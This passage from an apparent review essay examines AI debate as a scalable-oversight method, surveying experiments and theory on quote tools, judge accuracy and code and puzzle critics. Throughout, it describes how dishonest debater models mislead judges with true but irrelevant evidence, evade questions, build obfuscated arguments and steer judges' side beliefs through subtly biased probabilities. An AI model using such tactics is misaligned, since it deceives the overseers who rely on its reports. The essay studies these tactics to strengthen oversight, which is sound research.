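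In about 80% of its errors, the 8B judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the checker's "yes" as a sign that the debater's whole case was sound.

Exact matching largely avoids the first problem because a quote tool doesn't have to interpret a claim, though it may reject a passage that a debater has copied badly. Exact matching doesn't prevent the second problem, because an irrelevant passage can still be genuine. Parrish and colleagues found a possible sign of the second problem in human judges. Each additional extract supporting an answer made judges who read the arguments about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it.

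Who chooses what to check may also matter. In the informal game with a photograph, a debater who knew which claim was false could reveal the one pixel that disproved it. In the 2026 experiment, a judge who knew nothing about the continent had to guess which claims mattered. The honest debater might have used a single check much better, so the drop in accuracy is not good evidence that one well-chosen check can't settle a debate.

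Critics worry that checking gives the honest side too much help, but here a little checking helped the dishonest side. Success with an exact quote tool may therefore not predict success in oversight that relies on occasional checks by a fallible model. However, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time without any checks in debates about a hidden text, where neither side could prove anything. On its face, this suggests that honest debaters can win without verified evidence.

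There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The experimenter chose the debating model partly because it was cheap, and it may not have been good at deception. In a published sample from the debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater accepted the honest side's figures on iron production and lost tolls, and disputed only what they meant. It did not invent rival figures, the tactic Khan and colleagues feared most. The experiment also had no judge-alone baseline, so the wording of the two answers alone may have given away the right one.

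## Will real oversight have evidence that a judge can check?

Khan and colleagues defend the quote tool by predicting that useful debates will be "grounded in verifiable evidence." Debaters in physics could point to experimental data, debaters in mathematics might run a simulator, and others could quote trusted sources. If the prediction is right, removing the quotes makes an experiment less representative of real oversight, because it leaves the judge with nothing to check.

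Debate theory also supports this defence. In Irving and colleagues' account, debaters narrow a long dispute to one small claim that the judge can settle, so defenders can treat the hidden story and the quote tool as a stand-in for the judge's final check of that claim.

### Tracing a wrong total to one line

Suppose an expense sheet has eight lines, for £31, £58, £24, £67, £45, £52, £73 and £40. They add up to £390. The judge has not seen the sheet. Alice says the total is £400, and Bob says she is wrong.

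Alice first has to give a subtotal for each half of the sheet. She says £180 and £220, and the judge can confirm that these add up to £400. Bob accepts the £180 and disputes the £220. Alice splits that half into £97 and £123, and Bob disputes the £123, which covers the last two lines. Alice says those lines are for £83 and £40, and Bob disputes the £83. The judge looks at the seventh line and sees £73, so Bob wins.

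As in the debate about primes, if the total is wrong, there is always a wrong figure for Bob to dispute, wherever Alice puts the error. A sheet with a million lines would take 20 splits, and the judge would still look at only one line. The debate stays this short because, under its rules, a debater loses by abandoning a disputed point for a new one and can win by exposing one flaw, however many other points the opponent has made.

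In another version, Alice writes out every step at once and Bob points to a single mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the calculation consists of s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). About log₂(s) of them identify the operation that Bob disputes, and the other three are Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits. This assumes that Bob plays perfectly and so can always find the mistake.

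The judge of the expense sheet can add £180 and £220 without outside evidence, but must see the seventh line to check it. If nobody could show the judge that line, Alice would say £83, Bob would say £73, and the judge would have to guess. The quote tool provides this kind of evidence.

Some debates never need such a line. In the debate about primes, for example, the judge tests the last number by calculation. So the theory requires an end point that the judge can settle, which may be an inference, a calculation or an observation, but not a document that contains the answer. This helps the defenders, because many more questions have a checkable end point than have a complete and authoritative text. It also weakens their analogy, because the story experiments supplied much more than the theory requires.

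### When the final check is a human opinion

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended the theory to questions that no calculation or observation can settle, such as whether a study is well designed. The judge can consult an "oracle", a source of answers whose workings the theory does not describe. The oracle mainly represents human judgment, but it can also represent a search result or a sensor reading. The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs far less. Under certain conditions, the number of questions put to the oracle does not grow with the length of the debaters' work.

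In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, drop those with clearly flawed methods, and combine the rest statistically. One AI system carries out the plan and gives its reasons at each step, including text from each study. A second system follows along and can stop it at any step. Suppose the first system drops a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the second system objects, human raters judge the study, and the first system wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed.

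This procedure shows what the raters think of the study, but they could all miss a real flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that theories of this kind define the correct answer by human judgments. A story's text, by contrast, is fixed before anyone judges it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Mistaken verdicts could do more damage if developers train models on them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct learning problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner can be forced to make mistakes in proportion to d × k. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes, but not how many they usually cause.

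Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge who can see only part of the evidence. They describe the world as a long list of features, like the pixels of an image, some of which determine the answer. Each argument reveals one feature. The judge can verify only one feature per debate, but they assume this is enough to deter lies, because the opponent would point the judge to any false claim.

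The judge may get the wrong answer even if neither debater lies. The debate succeeds if each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature that matters, but with one turn too few the answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be loose as sound. All ten are sound, but the honest debater has time to show only five. If the dishonest debater talks about something else, the judge will put the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 32.

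The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model ignores the fact that debaters choose their evidence strategically. A sensible judge might do better by reasoning that the opponent would have shown a loose bolt if there were one. The model's debaters also cannot make broad claims, such as "all ten bolts are sound", and challenge the other side to find an exception. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success. Without them, the model is more like Khan and colleagues' quotes-only test than like the expense sheet.

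### Judges in the story experiments read everything

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original proposal is stricter than their experiment. In the proposal, the judge rules on one small part of the argument, and that ruling decides the debate. Their judges read and weighed the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues find it encouraging that debate still worked.

But this means a verified quote had a different role from the seventh line of the expense sheet. Looking at that line settles the last disagreement and ends the debate. A verified quote can appear in any round and support either answer, and the judge still has to decide how much it matters. The story results therefore show that judges can use certified evidence, but they provide little evidence that debaters can narrow a hard question to something that can be certified, which is the part of the theory real oversight would depend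 on most.

Researchers at OpenAI tried to get people to do this in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics problems. The researchers came to prefer these problems to questions about a text, partly because they involve concepts unfamiliar to the judge. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or return to the strongest part of the case. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

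The team then changed the rules so that each round was about one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge decided the debate on the last round. This exposed a new problem. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, and a dishonest one could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. So the team let debaters question copies of their opponent that could not consult each other, and quote the answers to the judge. Developers can easily copy an AI system, but human debaters can only approximate copying, for example by playing in teams of two.

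A judge can check quotes from the debate itself without a source text, because any debate can have a reliable record of what each side said. Defenders of quote checking can therefore point to one form of verified evidence that will always be available. A judge can use the record to catch a debater who gives contradictory answers, but not one who tells the same false story every time.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also makes narrowing the disagreement part of the procedure, but the AI systems cooperate instead of competing. They reduce the disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

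### Does a research result support its claim?

A judge can check many kinds of evidence in research. A tool can confirm that a sentence is in a paper or a number is in a data file. Someone can run the published code on the published data to see whether it reproduces the result, and a laboratory can sometimes repeat the experiment. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof, but as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions, the formal theorem may not match the informal claim people care about.

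It is harder to certify that the evidence justifies the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, but its instructions may not mention this. If it does so anyway, every number in its paper could be genuine, and the evidence against it would be the list of analyses it ran but left out.

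An opponent can point to those analyses if the computer automatically logs everything the agent runs. If the agent keeps its own notes, a quote tool can check quotes only against what the agent chose to write down. The evidence available to a judge therefore depends partly on what people arranged to record before the work began. The story experiments don't have this problem because the debaters did not write the story.

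Li and colleagues' main example is a claim about a whole body of research. Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, everyone agrees to go by the majority, and Alice says that 66 papers are correct and support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17. Bob does not need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of being misdescribed. Checking ten independent picks would expose Alice about 95% of the time.

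If Alice instead claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one false claim may decide the matter, and checking one at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Li and colleagues' rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends this heavily on individual pieces of evidence. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) relies on a similar condition in one of its methods for checking a single AI system with no opponent. A few spot checks are enough if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of wrong answers. The checker can consult a human expert or a database such as the web.

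*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. For example, if a conference schedule has 200 requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the error. A quote tool provides no such known chance when a debater chooses quotations to support its own side. An opponent can make up for this by quoting the damaging passage, but only if it finds that passage.

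The last step in Li and colleagues' example is also much harder than matching words, because a person has to judge whether the chosen paper is correct and whether it supports the claim. If a whole field uses the same faulty measure, most of its papers may be wrong in a way that a judge trained in that field would not notice.

Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to debates that draw on the published literature, which contains far more relevant evidence than one short story. Research does seem to fit their defence best, because debaters can certify many of the facts. But the judge needs expertise to get from those facts to a verdict, and the story experiments did not test that step.

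### Which policy should a government adopt?

Kovařík and Carey mention the choice between two immigration policies as a question on which a compelling lie might beat the correct answer. The debaters could certify the text of each bill, the official employment figures and the published results of a similar policy abroad, but not what either policy would do, because that has not happened yet. If they narrowed their dispute as Alice and Bob did with the expense sheet, they might disagree about whether wages in construction would fall by 2%, and the judge would have no line in a document to check.

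The judge could ask experts about that last claim, as in the caffeine example, and would then have certified an expert opinion. Long forecasts have another problem, which Irving and colleagues describe for simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome at every step and still reach a very improbable result, so an opponent who must name one bad step cannot find any. For example, if a forecast has 20 independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 1%.

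Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient protocol deals with this by having the two debaters generate the random outcomes together, so neither can choose them. It works if people can estimate the probabilities at each step and small errors in those estimates don't add up enough to change the conclusion. Forecasts of a policy's effects may well meet neither condition.

A judge deciding on a policy also has to combine many considerations, and a short debate may give a distorted sample of them. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which each fact independently raises or lowers the odds of an answer, and each side presents its strongest facts first. Suppose ten facts favour a policy, each doubling the odds that it is the better one, and two facts count against it, each dividing the odds by eight. Starting from even odds, a judge who heard everything would reach 16 to 1 in favour, or about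 a 94% chance that the policy is better. If each debater has time for only two facts, the judge ends up at 16 to 1 against, or about 6%, even though every fact is true and a tool could have verified all of them.

Irving and colleagues suggest a remedy in which one debater summarises all the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. The honest debater could then say that there are ten favourable facts of about equal weight, and the opponent would have to name one that is false or overstated. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they do not know whether it works in general. People also disagree about how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, and checking facts will not settle that.

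Even if the judge reaches the right verdict using only true claims, the debate may still have influenced what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and picks evidence that points that way. The judge has verified that the bridge is unsafe, but may now also blame the maintenance crew, even though nobody debated the cause.

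Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. Their debater shifts each probability it reports slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. Small enough shifts barely change its chance of winning, but the information they carry builds up over the rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also object to a consistent lean across several rounds. Checking four times as many rounds roughly halves the smallest lean this test can detect. The test gives the judge more work, and it limits steering but doesn't eliminate it.

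The proof measures how much information the transcript contains about the hidden message. It does not show that a human judge would notice the message or act on it. Steering of this kind leaves the verdict correct, so the proof does not suggest that the accuracy figures from the story experiments are too high. But it does identify a harm that those figures cannot measure and that a quote tool cannot prevent, because the tool checks each passage and not the choice of passages. Although a side belief about the plot does no damage in a reading test, a side belief formed during a policy debate could affect the next decision.

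### Knowledge that a model cannot cite

A debate about a task beyond human ability can still end in a claim that people can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. Its premises are that a certain object is "the left adjoint of a forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that the object must be unique.

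Irving and colleagues admit that readers may find this example unsettling, and they do not know whether people could judge such inferences reliably. The example also depends on the argument having a formal structure. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody has formalised, and a judge who does not understand them cannot follow the steps mechanically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory is similarly limited to work that the debaters can write out in steps that people could check given enough time. They leave open how to handle work that no human-readable record could justify.

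This may exclude much of the uncitable knowledge that models learn in training, which Khan and colleagues call "parametric knowledge". Lechner and colleagues think that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come more from knowing facts about the world that people don't than from raw computation. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This problem looks impossibly hard to compute, but they think AlphaFold succeeds because it has learned what real proteins tend to be like. If they are right, uncitable knowledge is a central case for oversight, and both the story experiments and most of the theory leave it out.

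A judge who cannot check the evidence for an answer might rely on the model's track record, but that record does not help the judge choose between two debaters who are copies of the model. Suppose a model predicts from a scan that a patient will develop a disease, but cannot explain why. The hospital could certify how often the model was right about earlier patients, which is a good reason to take the prediction seriously. If two copies of the model then debated the prediction, with one assigned to argue the wrong side, both could cite the same record. The record is evidence only about the answer the model gives when it has not been assigned a side, and an overseer who trusts that answer does not need the debate.

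A direct test can sometimes replace the explanation. Barnes and colleagues tried a debate question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team stopped using such questions because they wanted to study reasoning and did not expect debate to work when a debater knows that something is true but not why. The slinky question is easy for Khan and colleagues' defence to handle, since a debater could show the judge the video.

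Uncitable knowledge is therefore most troublesome when no one can test it before someone has to act. A claim about how a slinky falls is easy to test, because anyone can drop one and watch. But suppose a model predicts that a new alloy will crack after 30 years in a bridge, and cannot explain why. Engineers may be able to test this by speeding up the wear in a laboratory. If they can't, they will have to decide whether to use the alloy decades before there is conclusive evidence.

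## Does debate help AI judges when there is no source text?

Some debate experiments have no hidden document, so there are no quotes to check. These experiments test more directly whether debate's success depended on the quote tool. The judge sees the same question as the debaters and may be able to answer it unaided, so the judge-alone baseline is harder to beat than in the story experiments, where a judge working alone can do little better than guess.

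### Exam questions

Khan and colleagues tried debates of this kind before they turned to stories. Besides the failed attempt with Claude 2 as a weaker judge, they had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten public benchmarks. On nine of them, GPT-4 was less accurate after a debate than when it answered the question directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

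The judge-alone figure for each benchmark was the best result from several ways of prompting GPT-4, which put debate at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, the debaters often conceded, which made the judge's job easy and may have given debate an advantage.

GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in each benchmark, so Khan and colleagues wondered whether debate needed harder ones. They tried GPQA's science questions, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, and reported informally that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively. Debate can only help on questions that are too hard for the judge but not for the debaters, and there were few such questions for these models.

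### Nine tasks, with and without an article

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered general knowledge, science, arithmetic, logic and common misconceptions. The ninth used questions about images that the judge could also see. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

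The table shows how each judge did after a debate, compared with answering alone.

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden article | Five text tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters it judged. They conclude that debate without an article helped the judge slightly or not at all. Even GPT-3.5's improvement is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a common correction for testing four judges, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Debate also made no significant difference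 on the image questions (p = 0.11).

These results fit the critics' view that much of debate's benefit came from the hidden text. But some features of the experiment may have masked a benefit. For most multiple-choice tasks, Kenton and colleagues paired the right answer with a wrong one picked at random, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting wrong answer. A judge can often reject a random wrong answer without help, so debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy.

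Judging debates may also be unfamiliar to the models. Kenton and colleagues suspect so because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, and they suggest training models to judge. The simpler remedy of showing the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement, and asking it to reason before answering either made no difference or made it less accurate.

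### An adviser who chooses its own answer

Debate beat consultancy on the tasks without an article, but in that comparison the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On these tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could have matched that accuracy by always agreeing with it.

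Debate's advantage over consultancy on these tasks depended on assigning the consultant an answer to defend. When the consultant chose its own answer, the strongest judge was about as accurate with consultancy as with debates in which one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. The weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

Yet debate made judges much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, although they also rejected more of its correct answers. As an invented example, suppose the model is right on 84 out of 100 questions. With a consultant, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and catches 15% of the wrong ones. In a debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is almost the same, at 82% with a consultant and 81% in a debate, but the judge accepts about 14 wrong answers with a consultant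 and only 6 in a debate. If developers train a model on these verdicts, the debate verdicts will reward fewer of its mistakes.

### The same science questions with and without a text

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA's questions in two tasks. In one, the debaters and the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the other, the debaters also had a text they could quote to the judge. Because the questions were the same, comparing the two tasks should show how much a source text adds.

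But the text was the expert's explanation of the correct answer, so it gave the debaters knowledge as well as something to quote. If judges do better in this version, the reason may be the quote tool or the debaters' extra knowledge of chemistry.

Experimenters could separate these effects by giving the debaters the explanation in both versions and switching on the quote tool in only one. They could also replace the explanation with a textbook chapter that covers the subject without answering the question. The honest debater would then have to find the relevant facts and reason from them, as in most real research.

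### Why judges got debates wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that had no source article and that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about simple, artificial logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and rules, such as that Fae is a cat and that all cats are carnivores, and the task is to work out what follows. Each debater defended a chain of reasoning, and one of the two chains contained false steps.

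In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not use that point. In the remaining debate, the honest debater argued badly. In the story debates, the usual problem was that the honest debater chose quotes poorly.

The other 12 failures came from TruthfulQA and had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly, and in one, the judge made a logical error. In another two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In the last, the judge could not have settled the question without verified information from outside the debate.

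A tool for certifying evidence would clearly have been needed in only one of the 24 failures. This is evidence against the idea that debates without a source text fail because debaters can't prove their claims. But the sample is small, and half of it consists of logic problems, which could not have shown a lack of evidence because they include every fact needed to solve them. Failures on questions about medicine or history might be quite different.

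### Checking an answer without a source text

The logic problems show that a judge can have a way to check what debaters say even without a source text. The same is true of computer code. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts with 0 as the largest number so far. A critic says that the program fails on a list containing only −3 and −1. The judge can work through the program line by line and see that it returns 0 instead of −1. The same check would also show if the critic had made up the fault.

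The judge can check the critic's example directly, like the single pixel in the photograph game. Other questions offer no such check. If two debaters disagree about whether an enzyme works at low temperatures, a judge who does not know cannot find out by thinking harder and needs a reference or an experiment.

Success with code or logic therefore shows that debate can work without certified quotations, but not that it can work when the judge cannot check anything. Even with code, the judge has to do the checking and may do it badly.

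### A critic for code and logic puzzles

The strongest evidence that debate can help AI judges without a hidden text comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, accepted or disputed the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

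Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned an answer to defend. The critic could agree with the proposer, and in the consultancy comparison the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This makes consultancy a fairer baseline than it would be if the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by giving the same verdict every time. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". For each verdict,

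F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m),

where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, a the number of times it gave it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have given it but did not. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A judge who accepts 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is right 84% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.75.

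The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the solution for itself instead of summarising what others said.

| Debaters; judge | Task | Solved alone: debater; judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy; debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
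| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%; 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%; 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%; 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%; 91% |
| Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%; 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%; 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%; 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%; 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%; 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%; 53% |

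Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, reducing the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Extra text alone does not seem to explain the gain. When two of the code judges received a second independent consultant instead of a critic, one did not improve significantly and the other got worse.

The researchers looked for differences between the pairings that succeeded and those that failed. In the three that succeeded, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was barely better or no better. Those judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to report the critic's disagreement as an opinion instead of testing it.

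This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in all three successes and both failed in the other two, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether each is necessary. A judge can hardly learn from a critic no better than itself, however carefully the judge checks. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a much better critic is paired with a judge that does not check.

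### How much of the gain depends on the comparison?

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank when the researchers changed the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. The researchers tried simpler instructions, then replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters. The table shows macro-F1 scores as percentages, with differences calculated before rounding.

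| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Scores barely changed with debate but rose by up to 13 points with consultancy. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at assessing a lone proposer. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The 1.9-point difference in the last row is not statistically significant.

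The pattern resembles the contrast between the story experiments and Kenton and colleagues' tasks without an article. Debate helps most when the judge does badly without it, either because it has not seen the story or because it struggles to assess the code. An overseer of superhuman systems would often be in that position. But a judge can also be too weak to benefit, as Gemma 7B may have been. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%.

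The code and puzzle results have a more serious limit as evidence about quote checking, because the experiment gave the critic no reason to lie. In the successful pairings, the judges who heard a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have got similar verdicts by asking the critic directly. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might lie, and the experiment did not test that danger, which is the one the quote tool guards against.

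Careful checking can also go wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes accepted a solution that both debaters called correct, then rejected it after hearing the full debate. In the cases the researchers examined, the judge had often invented its own example of a failure and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it. Running the program on that example would have caught the mistake. A tool that runs code for the judge would be the closest equivalent of the quote tool, and it could settle what a program does on a given input.

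### When the answer key is wrong

Experimenters need a reliable way to check the judge's verdict, and even coding tasks do not always provide one. The same researchers had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. Debate appeared to make judges much less accurate, as they accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution.

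The researchers traced it to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked the judge wrong. An automatic review later flagged at least one problem in 646 of the tasks, mostly ambiguous instructions.

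Mathematics caused a different problem in pilot debates. In a question about giving sweets to 25 students, a proposer misread the question and reached the wrong total of 300. The critic confirmed that the numbers from 0 to 24 add up to 300 and endorsed the answer, although these were the wrong numbers to add. The researchers left mathematics out of their main experiment, partly because a right final answer can also follow from reasoning that nobody has properly checked.

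### A calculator for the debaters only

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tried to give debaters an advantage over the judge with tools instead of a source text. On 100 school-level arithmetic problems, some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. This is closer to the advantage a real AI system might have over its overseer, since both can see the problem but only one can run certain checks.

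They also proposed a measure of success called the agent score difference. It is the reward an AI system would get for arguing for the right answer minus the reward it would get for arguing for the wrong one. If a judge gives a truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying adviser's answer 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A larger difference gives the system more reason to be truthful. Judge accuracy doesn't always reflect this incentive, because a judge who believes whatever an honest model says will be accurate but will give the model no reason to stay honest.

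For their main results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. When the judge gives the right answer probability p and the wrong one 1 − p, the score for answering alone or after a debate with simultaneous turns is

2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2.

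A score of 1.235 for the judge alone therefore corresponds to an average probability of 81% for the right answer. The two versions of debate with simultaneous turns scored 1.383 and 1.423, or about 85% and 86%. So debate helped a little, and its large lead over consultancy was mostly due to consultancy's poor scores. Judges who could question a one-sided adviser even did worse than judges who only read one argument.

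The experiment provides little evidence about the calculator's effect. The reported averages combine debaters that had one with debaters that did not. The researchers also deliberately based the wrong answers on misunderstandings of the problem, such as reversing "more" and "less", because a debater with a calculator would be unlikely to add two numbers wrongly. A calculator cannot resolve a disagreement about what the problem means. A better test would give debaters a tool that is relevant to their disagreement, and compare judges who can see certified results from it with judges who must rely on the debaters' claims.

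### Expert questions that the judge cannot check

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* tested debate on questions where the judge had no source text and little ability to check the answer. Its 620 multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are all expert-level. The researchers kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

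On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% of the time after a debate. The debates seem to have helped by narrowing the choice, and the arguments seem to have added nothing on average. A judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the debate presented only two, one of which was always correct, so a coin toss between them would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy varied by model pair and question set. After debates on GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was right 64% of the time with one pair of models and 69% with the other. Some of this accuracy may come from favouring the generally stronger model, because it fell to 57% and 62% when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right after only 33% to 44% of debates.

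Judges did better, at 57.0%, when they read separate explanations from the two models instead of a debate. They did best, at 62.1%, with the cooperative method that *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes, in which the models may change their answers. But the judge contributed almost nothing to that result, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. If they agreed on a false answer, this judge would almost always accept it.

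## Does debate help human judges on questions about the real world?

In the story experiments, human judges were right after 84% or 88% of debates. The results with human judges are weaker in debates without a hidden text. The earliest such tests were OpenAI's physics debates in 2019.

### Physics puzzles

The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters understood such puzzles well, but the judges found them confusing. The debates had no source text that settled the question, although the researchers mention in passing that debaters might quote Wikipedia on general points.

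Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Free-form debates fell too far short for the team to keep using them, but the team published no accuracy figure. The story debates would also have missed this target. The team also dropped a plan to compare judges' answers before and after a debate, because the comparison slowed down work on the rules. The physics debates therefore show that dishonest debaters often succeeded, but not whether judges did better than they would have alone.

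### An error that nobody can find

New rules dealt with some of the dishonest debaters' tactics, such as evading questions. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes one that the rules did not stop, the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the error. In the debate about the expense sheet, by contrast, Bob could always see which half contained the wrong figure.

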